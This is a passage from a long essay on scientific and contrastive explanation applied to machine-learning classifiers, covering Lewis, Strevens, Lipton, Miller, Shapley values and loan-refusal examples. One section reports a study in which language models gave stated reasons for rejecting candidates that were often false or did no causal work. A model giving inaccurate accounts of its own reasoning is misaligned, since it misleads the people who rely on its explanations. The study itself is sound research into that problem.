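Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, reaches a view close to Lewis's by a different argument. Railton imagines an ideal text for each event, containing all the relevant laws, their derivation from theory and the facts they apply to. People hardly ever produce such a text, but a statement carries explanatory information if it would reduce someone's uncertainty about what the text contains. Some statements carry more of this information than others. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that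 rock contains uranium" supplies one central fact and omits the physics of decay and the workings of the counter. "This muon decayed because it was unstable" supplies less, but it rules out the possibility that another particle knocked the muon apart. Railton admits he has no satisfactory definition of this kind of information, so the theory can at best rank answers roughly.

In some cases even the ideal text would not contain what the questioner wants. Railton describes a herbicide that cuts a milkweed plant's chance of surviving the next day from 0.9999 to 0.05. One sprayed plant survives. The full explanation is that it had a 5% chance of surviving and, by chance, it did. If the process is truly random, there is no reason why this plant lived rather than died, and Railton says an explanation should not try to supply one.

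### Why "boiling" is better than a list

The answer "the water was boiling or someone hit the flask with a hammer" is true and rules out many other histories, so it should also explain the crack if partial information is enough. Lewis accepts that it carries information but considers an answer defective when it is "unduly disjunctive", meaning that the possibilities it leaves open are too different from one another.

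Michael Strevens makes this a requirement. His method starts with a detailed description of the causes that guarantees the event, then removes details as long as the guarantee holds. To keep out alternatives like the hammer, he requires the remaining possibilities to be cohesive, meaning that they all produce the event in a similar way.

Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, illustrates the idea with Suzy, who breaks a window with a rock. Learning that a rock of another colour would also have broken it, and that a much lighter one would not, is useful, but learning that a bomb would have broken it is not. Hall adds that similar starting points are not enough. A slightly harder throw might send the rock past the window faster than sound, so that a sonic boom shatters the glass, which is a very different way of breaking it from hitting it with the rock.

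Strevens suggests that fundamental physics might settle what makes two causal processes similar, which Hall finds hopelessly optimistic. Hall proposes instead that we group processes in whatever way best organises our knowledge of causes. He compares this to making sense of a baffling sequence of numbers that begins 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3. When the sequence is written in rows of four, the columns are the odd numbers, the powers of two, the Fibonacci numbers and the primes. The new arrangement helps the reader understand the sequence without adding any numbers.

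A more formal option is to arrange properties in a space by similarity and count a region as cohesive if it is all in one piece. "Red or orange" is then cohesive, because the two colours border on each other, but "red or green" is not. The word "or" is therefore not a reliable sign of a bad disjunction. In the flask example, "molecule A or molecule B" is also cohesive, because it picks out two similar collisions. So is "boiling", which covers a huge number of similar collisions. The answer becomes a mix of dissimilar causes only when it includes the hammer.

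### Does the molecule leave the boiling with nothing to do?

Jaegwon Kim defended the principle that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation, which seems to threaten general answers. If two explanations each cite something sufficient for the event, we need to know how they are related. The two causes may be the same, one may depend on the other, or both may be parts of a larger cause. Otherwise, unless the event is overdetermined, we must reject one of the explanations.

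The principle doesn't force a choice between the molecule and the boiling, because they are not independent. The boiling consists of molecules in motion, including the one that broke the bond. Kim's argument does challenge the view that the boiling made its own causal contribution. Jackson and Pettit concede that the boiling did not produce the crack and say it was causally relevant only because it ensured that something would. Critics reply that ensuring a cause is not the same as being one. This dispute matters a great deal in the philosophy of mind, where it bears on whether beliefs can cause anything if neurons produce behavior. It matters less for explaining why the flask cracked, since both sides accept the information about the molecules in the two answers.

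Kim's principle rules out independent rival explanations only if the explanation given is complete. An applicant who learns that her contract was too short can therefore dismiss other reasons only if she knows that the bank's explanation is complete.

Carolina Sartorio defends a stronger claim than any of these, that a disjunctive fact can itself be a cause. She looks for cases in which an outcome depends on "A or B" although neither A nor B seems to have caused it. In one case, a train without brakes is heading for the left-hand track, where it will derail because a rail is missing. The left and right tracks join further on, and a man is stuck beyond that point. Ann switches the train to the right. Ben, who knows nothing about Ann, replaces the missing rail on the left. The train takes the right-hand track and kills the man.

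Ben's repair does not seem to have caused the death, because the train never used the left-hand track. Ann's switch does not seem to have caused it either, because once Ben had repaired the rail, both routes led to the man. Yet if neither had acted, he would have lived. His death depends on the fact that Ann or Ben acted, so that fact appears to be the cause.

The obvious reply is that Ann did cause the death, and that Ben's repair was only an unused backup. An effect can have a cause without depending on it. In an example Hall discusses, one neuron makes a second fire while blocking a signal from a third that would otherwise have made the second fire. We still say that the first neuron caused the second to fire. Sartorio's defenders can answer that the railway is different because the same train was coming whatever Ann did. So the argument depends on whether choosing a route counts as causing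 the arrival, and people's judgments about that are not firm.

Lewis would reject the conclusion in any case. If a match lights when someone strikes it in the evening, Lewis thinks it absurd to add a second cause, the match's "being struck in the evening or twirled in the morning". Lewis takes causes to be events and denies that there are disjunctive events, although disjunctive information about ordinary events can still explain. This objection has less force against someone who, like Sartorio, allows facts to be causes. The flask doesn't need a disjunctive cause on either view. A particular molecule broke the bond, and we say "A or B" only because we don't know which one did.

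### When two features carry the same information

Classifiers often receive features that rise and fall together. Suppose a bank records each applicant's income and income tax, and everyone pays tax at the same rate. If the bank rescales both to have an average of 0 and the same spread, the two numbers are identical for every applicant. Three models could then produce identical scores for each applicant, even though one doubles the income and ignores the tax, one doubles the tax and ignores the income, and one adds the two.

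For an applicant at −1 on both scales, all three models return −2. Two methods measure how much of this is due to her income and how much to her tax. The first replaces one entry with the average and leaves the other unchanged. The second hides entries and estimates them from those still visible. It reveals the entries one at a time, records how much each changes the expected score, and averages these changes over every order of revealing them. Here, the first entry revealed determines the other, so the first gets the full −2 and the second gets 0. Each entry therefore averages −1.

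| Model | Separate scores, replacing one entry | Separate scores, estimating hidden entries | Score for the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × income | Income −2, tax 0 | Income −1, tax −1 | −2 |
| 2 × tax | Income 0, tax −2 | Income −1, tax −1 | −2 |
| Income + tax | Income −1, tax −1 | Income −1, tax −1 | −2 |

The separate scores depend on the method and, with the first method, on the model. The score for the pair is always −2. It doesn't show which of the two features mattered, but the bank's past decisions would look the same under any of the three models, so someone who has only those decisions has no evidence for a more specific answer.

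A developer with access to the model has an advantage, because she can enter a low income with average tax and see whether the output changes. If the model ignores tax, a score for the pair hides that. The pair score is then like answering "molecule A or molecule B" when one more test would have settled which it was. However, no real applicant has that combination of entries, so the training data did not determine the model's response to it. In the simplest case, a linear model trained by plain gradient descent, which corrects its weights step by step, identical features always receive identical corrections, so the difference between their weights stays at its random starting value. The separate scores accurately describe this model, but they don't show whether income or tax is the better guide to repayment.

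Martin Jullum, Annabelle Redelmeier and Kjersti Aas developed groupShapley, which scores groups of features. It uses the same averaging as the second method above, but reveals a whole group at a time. The user chooses the groups, for example by putting strongly correlated features together. Grouping also saves computation, because thirty separate features have more than a billion possible combinations of known and unknown entries, while five groups have 32.

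A group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if an applicant has both a high income and a long contract, and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have a high income and, independently, half have a long contract, so the average output is 0.25. For an approved applicant, income and contract split the remaining 0.75 equally and get 0.375 each. Now the bank adds a column that repeats the income. If the method scores all three columns separately and estimates hidden entries as before, the contract gets about 0.417 and each income column about 0.167. The contract now appears to matter more than income, although the rule for approving loans is the same. Scoring the two income columns as a group restores 0.375 for income and 0.375 for the contract.

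Correlation alone doesn't make a sensible group. At the bank that used paper forms mostly during a recession, the form may correlate with low income, and an automatic procedure might group the two. The group's score could be correct, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether the problem was her finances or her paperwork. Income and tax make a more sensible group because they at least measure the same thing. Strevens's requirement is useful for checking the groups before anyone computes a score.

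On Buijsman's account of explanatory depth, which follows Woodward, an explanation must include a generalisation that covers the actual input and at least one input with a different output. An explanation is deeper if it correctly answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different, which it can do by using more abstract features, covering more cases or being more accurate. A score for a feature or group of features falls short of an explanation on this account because it identifies what matters without showing how the output depends on it.

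One of Buijsman's examples is a network that labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. A list of important pixels would identify the shovel. The explanation "the picture is mostly yellow" is less specific but deeper, because it groups those pixels by their shared colour and probably also holds for pictures in which other pixels are yellow.

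But a more general explanation can also be less accurate. Suppose that only low-density cholesterol causes heart disease. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" is then wrong about patients whose cholesterol is all high-density. If the two kinds always rose and fell together, the general claim would predict as well as the specific one, so nobody could discover the mistake from patients' records. But the general claim would mispredict the effects of a drug that changed only one kind.

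The bank's pair of features can fail in the same way. If a tax reform moves the applicant's tax from −1 to −1.5 and leaves her income unchanged, the model that doubles income still returns −2. The model that doubles tax returns −3, and the one that adds the two returns −2.5. The pair's score of −2 was correct for all three models before the reform, but we can't tell from it which result to expect afterward.

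## The spider and the beetle: what "rather than" rules out

An explanation can also omit a cause because nobody asked about it. Someone who asks why a program labelled a picture "spider" may want every feature that led to the label. Someone who asks why it chose "spider" rather than "beetle" wants only what separates the two. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates this with a simple classifier that identifies small animals from five features:

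| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

The classifier outputs "unknown" for any combination that isn't in the table. Changing any one feature of the spider would therefore change its label, so a complete answer to "why spider?" mentions all five features. "Why spider rather than beetle?" has a shorter answer: eight legs instead of six, eight eyes instead of two, no compound eyes and no wings. This answer omits the stinger because neither animal has one. But the label depends on the stinger as much as on the legs, since the classifier would label a spider with a stinger "unknown".

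Most people would shorten the answer further, to "because it has eight legs". That is true, but if only the number of legs changed to six, the classifier would output "unknown". It outputs "beetle" only when all four differences change. So a reader can't treat a single difference as a counterfactual explanation.

### What the questioner takes for granted

In Bas van Fraassen's 1980 theory, a why-question has three parts. The topic is the statement to be explained, here "the label is spider". The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation determines what kind of fact counts as an answer. For example, a user may want to know which features the output depends on, while a developer may want to know which training pictures produced that dependence.

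Someone who asks such a question assumes that the topic is true and that every other member of the contrast class is false. If the contrast class is "spider" and "beetle", the questioner has ruled out "beetle" before anyone answers. If the class contains all five possible outputs, the questioner has ruled out four, and the answer includes the stinger again because it helps to separate spiders from bees.

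The explanation "spider rather than beetle, because it has eight legs" rules out the outcome "beetle", but it doesn't rule out other causes, so the eyes, the wings and the stinger may have mattered too.

People often ask why something happened without stating the contrast class, so they can get an answer to the wrong question. Miller retells Alan Garfinkel's story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

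### Lipton's difference condition

The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a rule for choosing among causes, called the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P whose counterpart is missing from the events that ended without Q. The spider's eight legs meet this condition because they helped to cause the label, and the corresponding feature of a beetle, six legs, is absent from the picture. The lack of a stinger fails it because beetles also lack stingers, so the corresponding feature is present in the picture.

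Lipton shows in *Making a Difference* that we can ask "Why P rather than Q?" even when P and Q could both have happened, although "rather than" sounds as if they couldn't. Suppose someone asks why Jane rather than Frank won the Philosophy Prize, and learns that the committee sometimes awards two prizes. The question still makes sense, because the questioner assumed that Frank didn't win, not that Jane's winning had stopped him.

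In Lipton's other example, Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a brain disease caused by untreated syphilis. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains the contrast, even though Smith's paresis didn't prevent Jones from getting it too. If Jones also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis would still be a cause of Smith's paresis, but it would no longer explain why Smith rather than Jones became ill.

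Lipton uses the paresis case to argue against two rival accounts. In the first, we explain why P happened and then add that P made Q impossible, but this gives the wrong result for paresis. The second is David Lewis's proposal to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. This test accepts too many causes. Smith's syphilis would never have caused Jones's paresis, so it passes even when both men have syphilis.

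According to Lipton, "rather than" suggests incompatibility because we really want to compare Smith with himself, in a situation where he stayed healthy. We can't observe that, so we use Jones in place of the healthy Smith. By choosing Jones, we also decide which parts of Smith's past to hold fixed, namely everything the two men have in common.

That choice can decide which cause gets mentioned. The loan applicant with a high income, a short contract and a paper form had only one of the two points she needed. The bank approved her neighbour Ben, who also had a high income and a paper form but had a long contract. It also approved her neighbour Carla, who had a high income and a short contract but applied online. Compared with Ben, the applicant was refused because of her short contract, and compared with Carla, because of her paper form. Both explanations are correct, but each leaves out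 a change that would have got her the loan.

### Miller's definition and its repair

Miller turns the difference condition into a formal definition, based on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of what it is for one fact to be an actual cause of another. It pairs the actual values of some features with alternative values of the same features. In simplified form, the pair is a contrastive cause of "P rather than Q" if:

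1. The actual values are at least part of a cause of P.
2. Q is false.
3. In some possible situation, the alternative values are at least part of a cause of Q.
4. Each feature has a different value in the two halves of the pair.
5. No other feature could join the pair without breaking one of these conditions.

The fourth condition removes the stinger. The third deals with a problem Lipton left open. If someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, there is only one thermometer, so there is no second history to compare. Miller compares the actual case with a hypothetical one. A separate version of the definition covers questions about two actual cases, such as why the program labelled one picture "bee" and another "fly".

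For the spider, the definition gives four separate contrastive causes: legs, eyes, compound eyes and wings. Any one of them is a correct answer, so an explanation that cites only the legs doesn't rule out the wings as another cause. Miller proves that changing all the contrastive causes together produces the foil.

Under Miller's definition, a contrastive cause counts as an explanation only if it also tells the listener something they weren't already sure of. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, show that this requirement gives wrong results. In one of their examples, a forest burns if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match where there is spilled benzine. The listener knows that lightning struck, and that there was benzine if anyone dropped a match. If the listener asks why there was a fire rather than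 no fire, Miller's definition allows the answer "because nobody dropped a match" but not "because lightning struck".

McAreavey and Liu trace the fault to an early definition of explanation by Halpern and Pearl, which Miller had adopted. They propose two replacements, one based on Halpern's later revision and one on a proposal by Borner. Under both, the lightning counts as an explanation and the absent match does not, but the fire also counts as an explanation of itself.

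They also give a shorter definition that covers all three versions. It starts with any definition of ordinary explanation, then pairs part of an explanation of P with part of an explanation of Q in some altered situation, keeping as many features as possible whose values differ. This is equivalent to the three versions if the listener is sure that P and Q are not both true. A contrastive explanation is therefore only as good as the definition of ordinary explanation it uses. If that definition lets in irrelevant facts, comparing P with Q won't reliably remove them.

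### Pertinent negatives: explaining by what is missing

Miller's classifier has five features and a table that anyone can read, but for neural networks, researchers had to compute contrastive answers. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrows an idea from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills is more likely to have flu than pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives because their presence supports the diagnosis, and the sputum and chills are pertinent negatives because their absence supports it.

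For a classifier, a pertinent positive is a small part of the input that gets the same label when the rest is blank. A pertinent negative is a small addition that would change the label. For one handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have changed the label to 5. To find it, a program adjusts the blank pixels step by step, penalising large additions and any result that keeps the old label. With images, it can also penalise results that don't look like real digits.

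The program, rather than the user, chooses the foil. It compares the original label with whichever other label has the highest score, so the foil is usually the label that is easiest to reach. In a test on a large company's invoices, the network rated one invoice as medium risk. High risk was closer than low risk, so the program reported that the vendor was not on a list of forbidden parties. That helps explain why the rating was medium rather than high, but it doesn't help a vendor who wants to know why the rating wasn't low.

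Experts reviewed the explanations of 45 invoices and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. They accepted 86.6% and 88.2% of the features that two attribution methods scored as positive. These differences are small and come from few invoices, and an expert can accept a reason as sensible without knowing whether others mattered. Dhurandhar and colleagues also confirmed that every pertinent negative they found changed the label. But other additions may change it too. For example, a few strokes on the left could turn the same 3 into an 8. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that pertinent negatives are not a list of everything that had to be absent.

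*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual explanation. If so, a pertinent negative has the same gap as a counterfactual explanation.

Language models now give such explanations in words, but the missing fact they cite may not have affected their choice. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between candidates with short written profiles, then to name one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. One model said it rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length had no effect.

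Across 387 cases with three models and four candidates, adding the supposedly missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. With three other models, or with the original three and six candidates, the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the six-candidate test, even an irrelevant sentence attracted more choices when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate than to one the model hadn't mentioned. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific claims that a fact was missing were false, because the profile did contain it. A stated reason of this kind may therefore fail to identify even one cause.

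### Projection: discarding what two labels share

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) lets the user choose the foil. Its method uses the last layer of a neural classifier, which scores each label with a weighted sum of the same internal numbers. If **h** is the list of these numbers and **w** is the list of weights for a label, the label's score is **w** · **h**. The network scores "spider" higher than "beetle" exactly when (**w**<sub>spider</sub> − **w**<sub>beetle</sub>) · **h** is positive.

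Subtracting one list of weights from the other gives a direction, **u**. The method projects **h** onto **u**, keeping only the part of **h** that lies along **u**. The discarded part contributes equally to both scores, so removing it doesn't change the gap between them.

A network with two internal numbers shows what the projection removes. Let *s* be 1 if the animal has no stinger and −1 if it has one, and let *l* be 1 for eight legs and −1 for six. The score for "spider" is 3*s* + 2*l*, for "beetle" 3*s* − 2*l*, and for "bee" −3*s* − 2*l*. Subtracting the beetle's weights from the spider's gives **u** = (0, 4), so projecting onto **u** keeps *l* and discards *s*.

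| Picture | Spider | Beetle | Bee | Spider minus beetle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight legs, no stinger | 5 | 1 | −5 | 4 |
| Eight legs, stinger | −1 | −5 | 1 | 4 |

Adding a stinger leaves the gap between "spider" and "beetle" at 4 but changes the output from "spider" to "bee". An explanation of "spider rather than beetle" correctly omits the stinger, even though the output depends on it.

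Jacovi and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts people's professions from short biographies. They removed gender information from the network's internal numbers and measured how this affected the choice between each pair of professions, on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect was largest for "paralegal" rather than "attorney" (0.80), followed by "professor" rather than "teacher" (0.23). In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men.

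They also hid the names and pronouns in biographies that the network had labelled "paralegal". This cut the "paralegal" share of the two labels' combined probability by an average of about 10.5 percentage points when the foil was "attorney", but by only 0.02 points when it was "composer". Someone checking the network for bias could ask why it chose "paralegal" rather than "composer", get an accurate answer, and not discover that names and pronouns affect its choice between "paralegal" and "attorney".

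Another test measured how much the predictions relied on the discarded part. The network's probabilities for the paralegals changed far more when the researchers kept only the direction separating "paralegal" from "attorney" than when they kept only the one separating "paralegal" from "surgeon" (4.68 against 0.78 on a standard measure of divergence). Presumably the network recognises paralegals largely by signs of legal work, which they share with attorneys but not with surgeons.

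The same issue arises with image classifiers. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that explains why a classifier labels a bird a spoonbill rather than a flamingo by highlighting the bird's neck. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) presents a way to show the evidence that two labels share. The program extracts ten recurring visual patterns from a network's internal numbers and calculates how much each adds to the gap between the two labels' scores. It then splits each contribution into its effects on the two labels.

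For "beagle" rather than "English foxhound", several important patterns raised both scores, so their effects partly cancelled out. Visser and colleagues interpret these patterns as evidence of a dog or a hound in general. For "beagle" rather than "Rhodesian ridgeback", which the network confuses less often, more of the patterns favoured "beagle". In the spider example, reporting both scores would show that the missing stinger adds 3 to each, while reporting only the gap would show 0. The extraction loses some information, so Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact sizes of the scores.

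### Is every explanation contrastive?

Some philosophers think that every explanation has a foil, even if nobody mentions it. Shan illustrates their argument in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* with a piece of copper that burns green. "Why did it burn green?" could mean "rather than yellow" or "rather than not burning", and each needs a different answer. Contrastivists conclude that the question has no satisfactory answer until someone supplies the contrast. Their opponents reply that a person may want to know what produces a green flame without having any other colour in mind.

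The opponents also try to reduce contrastive explanations to ordinary ones. David-Hillel Ruben proposed that explaining P rather than Q means explaining P and how P prevented Q. That works for a race with one winner but not for paresis. Christopher Hitchcock proposed explaining P on the assumption that either P or Q is true. Shan finds this more promising, but doubts that an explanation with such an assumption is still non-contrastive.

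Hitchcock's version does make clear why the explanation leaves out the stinger. If we assume that the label is either "spider" or "beetle", then according to Miller's table the animal has no stinger. Because this follows from the assumption, it can't help us decide between the two labels.

In *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, Khalifa defends contrastivism by treating a request for explanation as an objection. Copernicus held that the Earth moves, and his critics replied that the stars should then appear to shift over the year. He explained why they looked fixed rather than shifting by arguing that they were much further away than people had thought. On this view, a good foil is something a reasonable person could have expected. Someone who expected "beetle" because the animal seemed to have six legs needs to hear only about the legs. The explainer can leave out the eyes without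 denying that they mattered, because nobody raised an objection about them.

Victor Gijsbers tries to reconcile the two sides. He argues that a contrastive explanation is one part of a full explanation, which would answer every possible contrastive question about the event. Shan objects that, by Gijsbers's own account, nobody ever gives a full explanation, so it is unclear what purpose the distinction still serves. Miller's toy classifier is an exception, since its table determines the effect of every possible change. But nobody could write out a useful equivalent for a large network, so its explanations will be partial on Gijsbers's view, whether or not they name a foil.

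An explanation without a stated foil may still have a hidden one. Jacovi and colleagues studied a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They looked for the words that mattered most to some of its mistakes, first with no foil and then with each of the other two labels as the foil. In the handful of examples they print, the words found with no foil matched those found with one of the two foils. A reader with the other foil in mind could easily misread them as explaining why the network didn't choose that label.

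## The loan refused on two sufficient grounds

An explanation can also leave out a cause because another cause was already enough. McDonnell imagines an automated system that refuses someone a loan, with the explanation that her employment contract is too short. But the system was trained on biased past decisions and would have refused her anyway because of her ethnicity. Lenders in Germany and the United States may not refuse loans on that ground, and a right to an explanation is meant to help enforce the ban. The explanation this applicant receives doesn't reveal that the system discriminates by ethnicity.

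It also misleads her about what to do next, because if she finds a permanent job and reapplies, the system will refuse her again. The statement "had your contract been long, the bank would have approved the loan" is false in her case, so a tool that checks its counterfactuals against the model would never print it. But a tool that prints one minimal sufficient set could correctly print only "short contract".

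McDonnell compares her case with a well-known puzzle about causation. Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy throws harder, so her rock arrives first and breaks the glass, and Billy's rock flies through the empty frame. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the window a moment later, so whether the window broke did not depend on her throw. Yet she obviously caused it to break. This was a problem for David Lewis's early theory, which defined causation in terms of dependence.

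### A backup or a second cause

The case of Billy and Suzy is one of pre-emption, in which one cause produces the outcome before a backup can. In overdetermination, both causes operate, as when two rocks hit the window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The cases differ in what happens between the throws and the breaking, so a table recording only who threw and whether the window broke would be the same for both.

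Likewise, one loan program might check the contract first and stop if it is short, while another might check ethnicity first. Both refuse exactly the same people, but the second would never have checked this applicant's contract.

Neural networks can differ in this way too. Let *A* be 1 if the contract is short and 0 if it is long, and let *B* be 1 if the applicant belongs to the ethnic group that the system penalises. An output of 1 means "refuse". Here are two tiny networks, each with one hidden unit *h* between its inputs and its output:

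- **Network 1:** *h* = max(0, 1 − *A* − *B*), output = 1 − *h*
- **Network 2:** *h* = max(0, *B* − *A*), output = *A* + *h*

| *A* (short contract) | *B* (penalised group) | *h* in network 1 | Output of network 1 | *h* in network 2 | Output of network 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In network 1, the contract and ethnicity both push the hidden unit down, and either is enough to keep it at 0, so its value is overdetermined. In network 2, ethnicity leads to a refusal through the hidden unit. A short contract switches that unit off and produces the refusal directly, so ethnicity is only a backup, like Billy's rock.

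Many explanation tools submit inputs to a model and examine only its outputs. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls the results black-box explanations because they don't depend on the classifier's inner workings. Such a tool must explain both networks in the same way.

The applicant's chances of getting a loan are the same whichever network the bank uses. Retraining could replace one network with the other without changing any decision, so it would be odd if the bank's guilt depended on which one it used, even though the choice of network might seem to affect whether the bank refused her because of her ethnicity.

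### The same scores for opposite rules

Both networks follow the rule "refuse if *A* or *B*". The opposite arrangement is "refuse only if *A* and *B*". Under either rule, the bank refuses an applicant with a short contract from the penalised group and approves one with neither property. The rules differ only for people with exactly one of the two:

| Applicant | "Or" rule | "And" rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
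| Short contract, penalised group | 1 | 1 |
| Short contract only | 1 | 0 |
| Penalised group only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A simple way to score a feature is to mask it, here by replacing its value with 0, and measure how far the output falls. Under the "or" rule, masking either feature leaves the output at 1, so both features score 0. Under the "and" rule, masking either one lowers the output to 0, so both score 1. These scores distinguish the two rules, but a feature that the bank never uses would also score 0. Under the "or" rule, the scores therefore can't show whether each feature is a sufficient ground for refusal or has no effect.

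Shapley values avoid that result. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members, and the popular tool SHAP uses them to explain classifiers. They average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be revealed, as in the earlier example of income and income tax. For a feature *i* in a set *N* of *n* features, the Shapley value is

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S* ⊆ *N*∖{*i*}</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

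Here *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are known. Computing it requires a rule for handling the unknown features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three common choices: take the unknown values from a single reference input, average over many reference inputs, or average over the inputs that share the known values. The calculation below uses a single reference input, the applicant with neither property.

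With two features, *S* is either empty or contains just the other feature, and the weight is ½ in both cases. For the short contract, this gives:

- **"Or" rule:** ½[*v*({*A*}) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*({*A*, *B*}) − *v*({*B*})] = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½
- **"And" rule:** ½[*v*({*A*}) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*({*A*, *B*}) − *v*({*B*})] = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½

The calculation for ethnicity is the same, so both features score 0.5 under both rules. Under "or", the first feature in the order gets all the credit, while under "and", the second feature gets it. That is the only difference between the rules, and averaging over the two orders removes it.

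Other ways of dividing the credit also give each feature 0.5 if they have two properties that most people would want: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the reference output, which is 1 here, and features with interchangeable roles get equal scores. Masking one feature at a time can distinguish the rules only because its scores add up to 0 under "or" and 2 under "and", rather than 1.

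The tie depends on the reference input, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral one. If the tool instead averages over all applicants, and half of them have each property independently of the other, each feature scores 0.125 under "or" and 0.375 under "and".

Each of those numbers is just half the gap between 1 and the bank's average refusal rate, which is 75% under "or" and 25% under "and". An "and" bank would also refuse 75% of its applicants if about 87% of them had each property, and both features would then score 0.125. So a reader who doesn't know how common the properties are can't work out the rule from the scores.

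Scoring the points behind the decision doesn't help either, because such scores leave out the threshold, as they did with the first loan applicant. If the system gives one penalty point for each property, it follows the "or" rule when it refuses at one point and the "and" rule when it refuses at two.

### One reason can hide another under either rule

Minimal sufficient sets and minimal change sets do tell the two rules apart:

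| | "Or" rule | "And" rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {contract}, {ethnicity} | {contract, ethnicity} |
| Minimal change sets | {contract, ethnicity} | {contract}, {ethnicity} |

When either the contract or ethnicity is enough for refusal, a tool that prints one minimal sufficient set can name the contract and omit ethnicity, as in McDonnell's case. A counterfactual explanation would have to mention both.

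When the refusal depends on both grounds together ("and"), the counterfactual is the explanation that can hide one of them. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, describe a woman with an income of €50,000 who learns that she would have got a loan with an income of €100,000. She would also have got it on her actual income if she had been a man. A lender who has to give only one true counterfactual can give the one about income and leave out the one about sex. Asher and colleagues argue that a fair explanation should expose such a bias.

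The swap reflects a general theorem that Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, using Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The theorem is that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal change sets, and vice versa.

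As noted earlier, a sufficient set must share a feature with every change set. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every change set is sufficient. Suppose such a set *S* were not sufficient. Then some input would agree with the actual one on *S* but get a different label. The features on which the two inputs differ would form a change set that shares nothing with *S*, which contradicts the assumption.

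A sufficient set is easy to overlook, even in a tiny model. Ignatiev and colleagues use a textbook decision tree that predicts whether someone will read an item or skip it. The tree predicts "skip" if the item is long, or if it is a follow-up by an unknown author, and "read" otherwise. For a short item that starts a new thread and has a known author, they say {short, new thread} is the only minimal sufficient set. But {short, known author} is also sufficient, because the tree predicts "read" for any short item by a known author, whether or not it is a follow-up.

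Their own theorem gives the missing set. The minimal change sets are {length} and {thread, author}, and the two minimal sets containing at least one feature from each are {length, thread} and {length, author}.

According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal change set. A complete list of either kind therefore includes every feature that matters in this sense, and readers can dismiss a feature only if it is missing from every set on the list.

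If the short contract is sufficient by itself, any change that reverses the refusal must include the contract, but ethnicity could be a second sufficient ground or play no role at all. If changing the contract alone would have reversed the refusal, every sufficient set includes the contract. Ethnicity alone was then not enough to cause the refusal, though it may still have been necessary. So a true counterfactual about one feature rules out the kind of bias in McDonnell's case, but not the kind in Asher and colleagues' example.

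Listing every minimal sufficient set can take a lot of computation because there may be exponentially many of them. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can often find one in practice.

### Which of the two was the actual cause?

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, which Miller's account of contrastive causes builds on, is meant to handle cases like Billy and Suzy. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, give its revised version. It starts from a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that determine how some of them depend on others. A fact, or a combination of facts, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

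1. The facts and the outcome both actually hold.
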